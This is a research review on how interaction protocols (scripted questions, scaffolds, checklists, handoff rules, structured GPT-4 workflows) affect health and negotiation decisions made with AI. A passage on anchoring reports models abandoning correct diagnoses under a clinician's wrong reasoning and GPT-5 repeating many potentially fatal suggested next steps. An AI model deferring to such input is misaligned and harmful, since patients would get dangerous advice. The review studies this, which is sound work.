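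The trial also didn't test the effect of asking questions in a fixed order. The researchers entered the symptoms into Ada themselves and gave ChatGPT the whole case description in one message. Participants saw only the finished result screens, so they couldn't leave out a symptom in the chat or misunderstand one of Ada's questions. The trial therefore compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from Ada, which the researchers had picked because it was among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests.

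The way each tool presented its results may explain part of the difference. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the tools while thinking aloud. One had been fairly sure that the case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Another decided to see a doctor quickly because there were so many possible diagnoses. In the trial, 13% of the ChatGPT group and 11% of the Ada group moved to a more urgent choice, while 4% of the ChatGPT group and 16% of the Ada group moved to a less urgent one.

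A good result for Ada is weak evidence about symptom checkers in general. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies. Symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, LLMs in 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The worst symptom checkers did far worse than people with no help, and the best did better than any LLM in the review, though those LLMs were of GPT-4's generation or older.

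Some of that spread comes from how researchers run the tests. In the conference talk *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen* ("comparison of initial assessment systems"), Kopka (2026) asked who enters the case and whether that person fills gaps with clinical knowledge. A doctor who answers an app's questions about an invented patient knows which details matter. One remedy he presented is to have at least three people enter each case.

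### Ada with real patients

Real patients answered Ada's questions themselves in a study at CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, which offered Ada in its app. Cotte and colleagues enrolled 1,470 adults between November 2023 and October 2024. Before answering the questions and again after reading Ada's report, the patients said what care they planned to seek. Three CUF doctors who had not treated them later judged what level of care each case needed. Six of the study's 11 authors work for Ada Health and four for CUF. The German research ministry funded the study, and CUF's academic centre audited the statistics.

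Among 363 non-emergency patients with ratings for both plans, the share planning appropriate care rose from 30.0% to 35.3%. The share who were unsure fell from 10.7% to 5.2%, while the share with an inappropriate plan stayed at about 59%. Ada gave the most appropriate advice on urgency in 77.0% of the non-emergency cases. As in the Oxford trial of open chat, good advice often didn't lead to a good decision. The 35.3% and 77.0% figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a patient could accept Ada's view of the urgency and still plan to see a specialist when a GP would have been enough. That was probably common, since 57.3% of the larger group planned to see a specialist after reading the report.

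Cotte and colleagues lead with a much larger gain, from 29.8% to 64.4%, but the second figure describes the care patients actually received, after the app had shown them links for booking suitable appointments. The study had no control group, so some of the change might have happened anyway as symptoms developed or appointments became available. The researchers also can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the links. If the app did cause the change, most of it came after patients had finished the questions and read the report, which suggests that an easy way to book the right appointment matters more than the questions.

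The records also contain two failures that more questions would not have prevented. The doctors could rate follow-up visits for 29 of the patients who dropped a plan to go to an emergency department, and 27 of those patients had not needed emergency care. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had recommended emergency care to both, but one saw a GP and the other a specialist.

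### Scaffolds and the things they leave out

A scaffold gives the user more freedom than a question sequence. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, a team led from Harvard, tested this kind of protocol in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (September 2026). They asked 800 people to prepare for a negotiation over food aid. Each person played an aid organisation that needed a militia-linked camp commander to let it in, and had 15 minutes to read 15 documents.

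The researchers randomly assigned people to four interfaces. The first had only the documents and a notepad, and the second added an open chat. The third also had a sheet that AI had filled in with each side's needs, the points of agreement and conflict, and possible deals. In the fourth, the same sheet started empty and filled up as the participant talked to the AI. Participants then answered questions without the documents, and an AI grader checked their answers against lists that two experienced negotiators had written.

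| | No AI | Open chat | Prefilled sheet | Sheet built with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the whole case | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of the risks in the proposed deal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| People who used the assistant | n/a | 81.9% | 62.6% | 90.8% |
| Assistant users who ever asked it to check or defend a claim | n/a | 10.3% | 7.8% | 14.4% |

Having any AI raised coverage by 3.65 points over having none (effect size 0.25). The two scaffolds together added another 2.36 points over open chat (effect size 0.16), with an uncertainty interval of 0.11 to 4.61 points. Most of that advantage came from the sheet people built up themselves, but its lead over the prefilled sheet was not statistically significant.

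Two problems weaken even this small result. Only about 45% of the people assigned to a scaffold finished the study, compared with 54.6% of those assigned to open chat, so the scaffold groups may have ended up with more persistent people. The chat assistant was the same model throughout, but a second model wrote the contents of the sheets. The scaffold groups therefore had both a different interface and an extra model, so the protocol may not explain the whole gain.

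The scaffolds helped most with topics that had a place on the sheet. Compared with open chat, they raised coverage of the main conflicts by 7.9 points and coverage of the commander's non-negotiable demands by 5.8. The sheet had no explicit place for the risks of the proposed deal, and coverage of them did not detectably improve. People using checklists can likewise overlook topics that aren't listed.

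The scaffolds did change what people asked for. Users who built up the sheet made a wider range of analytic requests, such as asking why the commander might resist a proposal, while most chat users asked the assistant to explain or summarise the documents. But only 72 of 2,992 messages across all the AI groups asked the assistant to check, correct or support a claim. A company that wants users to check an AI's work will probably have to build the check into the protocol, because showing users a good structure did not prompt them to check.

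### When the AI leads the questioning

An LLM can also conduct the interview itself, choosing each question in response to the last answer. In an early test, *MediQ* (2024) gave a model partial information about a simulated patient and let it decide whether to ask another question or commit to an answer. GPT-4 and Llama 3, then among the best models, struggled to gather the information they needed. Developers then began to train models for this skill. To measure whether the training worked, *ALFA* (2025) used the MediQ test and changed only the part of the system that wrote the questions, so that any difference in diagnosis came from the questions.

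Google's AMIE, a newer chatbot, interviewed 100 real patients under supervision, and the analysis covered the 98 who attended their appointments. AMIE follows five fixed phases but generates its own questions within each. It asks for the complaint, takes a history, tests its leading explanations, presents possible diagnoses and answers remaining questions. Before giving its assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct the summary.

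Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. We can conclude little about emergencies from these results, because clinic staff had already ruled out patients who needed emergency care. Two more people began a chat but had to leave the study when it emerged that they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their record, one a mental health problem and the other something related to pregnancy. Their cases show why an interviewer should check the starting complaint.

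A much larger trial measured how such an interview affects the doctor who sees the patient next. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, analysed 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups first spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot called PreA, which sent the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Doctors also rated PreA's reports far more useful than the control group's.

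The control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been an improvement, and a paper questionnaire might have provided much of the same benefit. The trial also provides no sign that doctors made better decisions. Their notes did not differ detectably between the groups, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the AI. After reviewing this trial, the AMIE study and several smaller ones, Sorin and Klang concluded that none shows whether AI helps clinicians identify a patient's main complaint more accurately.

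### The same model with and without a script

The closest test of structure against open conversation is a Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which offered US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Everyone got Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same app, and only the system prompt differed. The structured version told the model to gather context, explain what to expect, answer questions, suggest topics to raise and write a summary. The control version mainly told it to stay on health topics, avoid giving medical advice and keep a summary.

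| | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated the gathering of context comprehensive | 63.9% | 74.6% |
| Clinicians rated every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |

This is good evidence for the weak claim that the protocol matters when the model stays the same, but not evidence of greater safety. The difference in safety ratings could easily have been due to chance, and with both groups above 90% there was little room for improvement. The control chatbot also had instructions not to diagnose or recommend treatment, so neither group was likely to get the bad advice that a question sequence might prevent. Only 59 of the people who answered a later survey had seen a doctor by then, and about 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they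 had prepared.

Heavy dropout makes this randomised comparison less secure. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, but only 1,656 opened the chat, and the analysis covers 802. It includes half of those who started with a structured version but only 42% of those who started with the control, mostly because the researchers removed conversations that were empty, not about health or begun outside the intended route. Clinicians also rated only completed conversations.

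The study provides evidence on the objection that newer models will ask good questions without a script. Its control chatbot had no guidance on what to ask, yet clinicians were satisfied with how it gathered context in 63.9% of the conversations they rated. Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. In CARE-BENCH, the benchmark that reveals a patient's story in instalments, models asked for more information in only a third of the cases where that was the right next step. In the retest of the ChatGPT Health cases, 37% of free-text replies contained a question, although the prompts already included all the facts of the case. Models have improved quickly, so these rates may already be too low for the latest ones.

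Compulsory questions would be useful even if the rate were much higher. If a model asks about the onset of a headache 95% of the time, one person in 20 gets advice without being asked, and nobody can predict who that will be. Software can ensure that the question appears every time, whichever model is running. This matters most for the few facts that would make a seemingly routine complaint an emergency, such as a sudden onset or a missed insulin injection. For everything else, a capable model's freedom to follow up an unexpected answer is probably more useful than a fixed order.

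A service could combine the two by letting the model talk freely but holding back its advice until it has answers to a short list of compulsory questions. AMIE partly does this, with fixed phases but no fixed questions. Researchers could test such a design with the measure Sorin and Klang propose. They would ask patients separately what they wanted to discuss, then count how many had a main symptom or concern that the AI's summary left out or got wrong.

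## What did checklists, handoff rules and decision aids achieve without AI?

Hospitals used compulsory questions long before chatbots existed. With no AI model involved, any benefit had to come from the protocol or from anything introduced with it, such as training. The best-known example is a surgical checklist. Deaths fell by nearly half across eight hospitals after they introduced it, but it made no clear difference when almost every hospital in a Canadian province adopted it.

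### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, the checks include the patient's identity, allergies and airway. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps and expected blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics needed. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles, sponges or instruments are missing.

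*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. It compared patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with later patients in the same operating rooms. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison using routine records from 101 hospitals. Ontario's health ministry had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

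| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both drops in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but neither of the drops in Ontario was. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have helped a little there, but it almost certainly didn't halve deaths.

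The complication rates are harder to compare. Haynes and colleagues trained staff to follow each patient, while Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which they acknowledge are less reliable for counting complications. Ontario's figures also include many low-risk operations, about a fifth of them on eyes. But even among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, and that drop was not significant either.

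### Weak evidence or poor use?

One explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. A before-and-after comparison can mix a checklist's effect with that of anything else that changed at the same time. Both studies have this weakness, so it can't explain the disagreement by itself. But the eight hospitals also had a local investigator leading the project, support from management, and staff who knew that someone was counting complications. People often perform better when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not a data collector was in the operating room. This only partly addresses the concern, because the teams without an observer filled in the study's data sheets themselves.

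The results for individual hospitals show how hard it is to tell what worked. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose overall from 34.2% to 56.7%. At one hospital that share was already 94% and barely changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better team briefings or the effect of being watched might explain the drop. At another hospital, no patient received all six steps before or after the checklist was introduced. But the share given antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist seems to have fixed one serious omission there, the failure to give antibiotics correctly.

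Chance and selective publication could also make checklists look better than they are. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Researchers who studied only one of those six would have had a positive result to publish.

The other explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a critique published by Longwoods, critics objected to the Ontario study's methods and warned that the study might harm patients, though one of them had helped introduce the checklist across Canada. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and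 colleagues, 2014) includes both explanations in its subtitle, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?"

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. But a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference. The finding is therefore weaker evidence for the poor-use explanation than it appears.

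Training may matter too. Apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits either added extensive team training or used a longer checklist covering the whole hospital stay. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or education, so any difference would have to come from the quality of the training.

Randomisation would help separate these explanations. Haynes and colleagues decided against assigning the checklist to operating rooms at random because staff would have carried the new habits between rooms. Urbach and colleagues point out that researchers can randomise larger groups instead, such as whole hospitals.

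A simpler reason to expect a smaller effect in Ontario is that its hospitals had less room to improve. In the first study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at those in richer countries, where the drop could have been chance. Poor use and limited room to improve may both have contributed in Ontario, but we can't determine from the published data how much each did.

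AI companies face the same problems. An app can log that it displayed a compulsory question in every conversation, but users may have clicked through without thinking, so the log has the same weakness as Ontario's compliance figures. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes a study of a urinary catheter checklist in which the share of patients with a doctor's order for the catheter rose from 43% to 63%, but the increase in appropriate use was not significant. The study had a high risk of bias, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. A compulsory question will probably also help less once the model usually asks it anyway, just as the surgical checklist had less to add in a hospital that already gave antibiotics on time.

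### Handing over a patient

A doctor starting a shift depends on what the previous doctor says. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested I-PASS, a protocol for this conversation, at nine hospitals. I-PASS specifies what information one doctor must give the other, whereas most handoff rules for AI specify when a case should pass to someone else.

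As The Hospitalist's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* explains, the first four letters of I-PASS cover how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a to-do list, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The last S stands for synthesis, in which the arriving doctor sums up what they have heard so that the departing doctor can correct it. For a child with asthma, the departing doctor might say that she is the sickest patient on the ward, explain why she is there, ask for a check at midnight and say what to do if her oxygen level drops.

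Relias Media's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015) reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) by 30% in a multicentre quality improvement programme. The programme did not detectably change how long doctors spent with patients and families or at a computer. Because harm to patients fell, this is stronger evidence about safety than a study that only measures whether doctors mention more facts.

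The study doesn't isolate the effect of the five letters, though, because the hospitals also trained their junior doctors, had senior doctors observe handovers and ran a campaign to keep the programme going. *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs* reports that the share of junior doctors who said they had received handoff training rose from 60.3% to 98.9%, and the share who rated it very good or excellent rose from 27.8% to 72.2%. The study also shares a weakness with the checklist studies, because it compared the same hospitals before and after. A company that copied only the five headings into a chatbot would be copying the easiest part of the programme and might not get the same 30%.

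The last step of I-PASS may be the most useful one to borrow. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, the right condition often appeared in the chat but not in the user's final answer. Asking users to say what they had understood and planned to do would expose some misunderstandings while the chatbot could still correct them. We can't tell from I-PASS how well this would work with patients, because they don't share the vocabulary that doctors use with each other.

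### Decision aids

Checklists and handoff rules are mostly used by professionals. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites for people choosing between treatments or deciding whether to have a screening test. A typical one shows how many people out of 100 or 1,000 each option would help or harm.

There is much more evidence on decision aids, and most of it is about decisions rather than health. The 2024 edition of the review by Cochrane, which pools medical research, covers 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were also nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and they left the decision to their clinician less often. The aids probably helped more people choose an option that matched their informed values, although the reviewers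 were less certain of this. There was no clear difference in how much people regretted their decision.

These results support the weak claim that a protocol can improve decisions, and unlike the checklist results, they come from randomised comparisons. It is less clear whether they carry over to the safety of deployed AI. Someone considering a knee operation usually has days to read a leaflet, and several of the options may be reasonable. A person with a thunderclap headache has little time and one option that is clearly safest, so a decision aid would fail if the person learned more but still stayed at home.

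Printed aids are also a useful standard for judging AI. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built two versions of an AI coach to prepare people for difficult negotiations at work. They gave a comparison group a static handbook, which scored higher than both versions on empowerment and usability. They think the conversation forced people through the material in a straight line, when preparing for a negotiation means going back and revising earlier ideas. They recommend that future coaches show users an overview first, then a route through it, and only then a simulated negotiation.

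Neither measure shows who would have negotiated better. Still, given this result, a good printed guide might have closed some of the gap in the Harvard-led study of food-aid negotiations, in which people with AI covered more of the case than people with only the documents and a notepad. If a trial compares an AI protocol only with no help, we can't tell how much of the benefit depended on AI.

### The items nobody listed

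All of these protocols direct attention, which can make people less likely to notice what the designer left out. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this using diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from a tree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault tree for a car that won't start has branches for the battery (40%), the fuel (20%), the ignition (20%) and all other causes (20%). If the designer deletes the ignition branch, "all other causes" should rise to 40%. People shown the shorter tree might put it at only 25% and spread the other 15 percentage points over the battery and fuel branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees (1994)* tested several explanations for this pattern. It mainly supports the explanation that people don't easily think of causes missing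 from the page, though uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to adds to the problem.

*The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (Seow, 2011) examined the same weakness in computerised aids for internal control, the checks a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Participants whose aid tightly controlled how they worked were worse than those whose aid left them more freedom at identifying problems that the aid did not prompt.

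Ma and colleagues cite this experiment for what they call the "unprompted-item blind spot", which may be why their negotiation scaffolds did not improve people's coverage of a deal's risks. The scaffolds did no detectable damage, however. Seow compared two aids, so the experiment shows that a more restrictive aid makes the blind spot worse.

This is a drawback of forced question sequences, which are among the most restrictive aids. It also applies to rule-based alerts, because they appear only in situations that someone wrote a rule for. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, used reminders of this kind before it turned to an LLM.

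Experience may not protect people either. Among Ma and colleagues' participants without AI, each step up a four-level scale of negotiation experience was associated with covering about 2.6 points more of the case. That advantage disappeared in all three AI groups. However, the study did not require participants to be professional negotiators, and it measured overall coverage rather than the ability to spot a missing item.

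Ma and colleagues suggest treating a scaffold as a hypothesis about what the task requires and letting users change it. Their example is DISCERN, which lets managers build and revise the list of goals behind a workplace decision. That would help an expert who can see that something is missing. A patient who doesn't know that a skipped insulin injection matters has no reason to add it to the list, so designers still have to get the list right for the most dangerous omissions.

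## Can the order and form of AI advice improve doctors' decisions?

An early trial found little sign that open chat with an AI model improves doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though doctors can judge a chatbot's suggestions better than patients can. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors difficult cases, each with a history, examination findings and test results. The doctors named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis, chose the likeliest and proposed next steps. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and the rest had only the usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave the GPT-4 group a median of 76% and the other group 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with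 an uncertainty interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 scored 92% alone with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Of the 25 doctors with GPT-4, 5 had never used it before and 4 had used it only once. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions.

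In a small interview study, *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. Those who chatted freely with an LLM mostly looked up facts, scanned the reply for something that confirmed their view, and moved on. Five others first wrote a note to a specialist and used it as their prompt, and they engaged more deeply with the reply. The researchers didn't measure whether their decisions improved.

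Plain chat did help doctors in another trial, so the disappointing result for diagnosis is not a general rule. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 doctors to the same two conditions but tested patient management instead of diagnosis. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

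### A set workflow around GPT-4

Several of the same researchers then tried changing the protocol. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) wrote a long system prompt for GPT-4 without changing its weights. The doctor and the AI each analyse the case. The AI then puts both views side by side in a table that shows who proposed each diagnosis and summarises the evidence for and against it. The doctor can discuss any of it.

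The trial enrolled 70 US doctors and used the earlier trial's six cases and scoring scheme. In the AI-first version, 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. They could also ask for the table. In the AI-second version, 43 doctors answered without AI, then pasted in the case and their answers and read the AI's analysis and the table. They then kept or revised their answers.

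| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the trial | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| Usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Plain GPT-4 chat | 76% | not tested |
| Workflow, AI first | not tested | 85% |
| Workflow, AI second | not tested | 82% |
| Model alone | 92% | 90% or 87% |

Everett and colleagues give the model-alone score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results. They also give a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably a rounded median and the 87% an average. Either way, the model alone scored higher than both groups of doctors, though the difference was not statistically significant. An essay in JAMA, which Medical Economics covered in August 2026, argues that when AI consistently beats people working alone, AI alone generally also beats people working with AI.

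### Workflow or model?

Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to tailoring the AI for collaboration rather than to a more capable base model. Their best evidence is that doctors with usual resources scored about the same in both trials, and so did the model alone. If GPT-4 had become much better at these cases between 2023 and 2025, its score alone should have risen.

That argument deals with only one rival explanation. The trial had no open-chat group, so comparing the workflow with open chat means comparing two trials held a year apart. The doctors in the second trial were more used to AI (6 of the 70 had never used a generative tool, compared with 5 of the 25 who had GPT-4 in the first). OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 in ways that made it more helpful to someone typing a short question, which testing the model alone on complete cases wouldn't detect.

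The difference between the trials is also less certain than it looks from the headline scores. The workflow's gain over usual resources was 9.9 points with the AI first and 6.8 with the AI second, against 2 points for plain chat. Its advantage over plain chat was therefore about 8 points with the AI first and 5 with the AI second. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of 0 to 16 points for the first and −2 to 11 for the second, so the workflow may have been much better than plain chat or barely better.

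The 75% baseline is imperfect because it comes from the first answers of the AI-second group. Those doctors then looked at each case again, which might have raised their scores even without AI. The AI-first result is cleaner because it compares two randomly formed groups. Doctors who expect help may put less effort into a first answer, but the baseline is close to the 74% in the earlier trial, which suggests that these doctors didn't reduce their effort much.

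Even if the workflow produced the gain, getting the full case into the AI may have mattered more than comparing the AI's view with the doctor's. A facilitator showed every doctor how to paste in the whole case, whereas doctors in the earlier trial could type as much or as little as they chose. The AI-first group also scored at least as well as the AI-second group, even though its use of the side-by-side table was optional. A plain-chat group that had to paste in the whole case would settle this and be easy to add.

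### Anchoring in both directions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it. The AI may also anchor on the doctor's answer when the doctor goes first, and Everett and colleagues found strong signs of this in a sample of 58 cases.

When the AI went second, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. The 3% is a baseline for how often the two would agree anyway, because the AI had not seen the doctors' answers. The pattern for next steps was similar (52% against 24%).

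The system prompt had told the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's, but the doctor's answers were already in the model's input. Software could enforce the separation by withholding those answers until the model has produced its list. Otherwise, the AI may repeat a doctor's wrong diagnosis in what looks like an independent second opinion.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group on actionable decisions (the final diagnosis and next steps), though overall scores didn't differ detectably. The study didn't measure how strongly doctors anchored on the AI. Anchoring on a source that scores nearly 90% will usually help, but it is dangerous when the source is wrong.

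In the AI-second group, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 fell by one point out of four. The AI-first group has no matching figure because those doctors never recorded an opinion of their own. If doctors answer first, a hospital can count how often the AI made a decision worse, which is a practical advantage for safety.

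Models differ widely in how easily they anchor on a clinician's reasoning. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, with and without a scripted clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. With that reasoning, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, but almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

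The researchers also changed the protocol by telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced, adding a line in which the clinician admitted to being unsure, or doing both. For GPT-5, each of these three changes recovered the lost diagnoses. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer, which also counts as a protocol change, cut the loss to between 1.7 and 4.4 points, and a doctor would notice only a longer wait. On this problem, the newer model removed most of GPT-4o's loss, and a simple prompt change removed most of what was left.

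Prompts were less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions. The scripted clinician also proposed harmful next steps, and GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of those that reviewers thought could lead to death. With the different prompts, the figure ranged from 37.0% to 51.9%. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 resist wrong diagnoses but also made it less likely to accept correct ones. When a clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 kept its correct one 93.8% of the time with longer reasoning and 54.3% without. When GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its mind 26.3% of the time with longer reasoning and 86.4% without.

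### When the advice is wrong

In a randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences, researchers planted errors in some of the ChatGPT recommendations given to doctors. Veeva's registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in using ChatGPT or a similar model. Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 points lower than those who received sound ones.

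The researchers called this automation bias. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of ordinary misinformation. People reason badly from false information whatever its source, so a fall in scores doesn't show that the doctors trusted a machine too much. To show that, a trial would have to give some doctors the same false advice under a colleague's name. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Zwaan and Rodman, who worked on both the Goh and Everett trials, have also argued that researchers should ask whether a doctor and an AI together reason better than the doctor alone.

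The objection is right about the label. The 14 points also combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and only a group without AI could separate the two. Patients are no better off if the cause is misinformation rather than deference, but the remedy may differ. Changing how the advice looks should help if doctors defer to it because it comes from a machine, but misinformed doctors need either a model that makes fewer errors or an easy way to check its advice.

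Ease of checking seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

Developers often add citations so that users can check an answer, but a citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors who work in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the LLM's answers, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

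Most of those 23 reversals involved a source that seemed to support the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw support. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign support at random, so a doctor who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, every doctor had to evaluate the sources before answering again, which is more checking than most products require, and this didn't prevent the mistakes.

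In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, with advice from an AI. Over 560 assessments, the advice turned 29 wrong judgements into right ones and 38 right ones into wrong ones. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Whether assistance does more good than harm depends partly on how often the AI is wrong, which the interaction protocol can do little to change.

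The form of AI advice may still be able to warn doctors about errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

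The rating averaged the judgements of three other LLMs, so part of the gain may come from the additional opinions rather than the new display. Other models may also be better at spotting errors planted by researchers than errors that LLMs tend to share. In practice, far fewer than half of the recommendations would be wrong, so a hospital would need to know how often the light turns red for good advice before relying on it.

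### Explanations for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

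| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think seeing the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. The last row partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw the list, but those who saw a bare diagnosis rejected it just as often.

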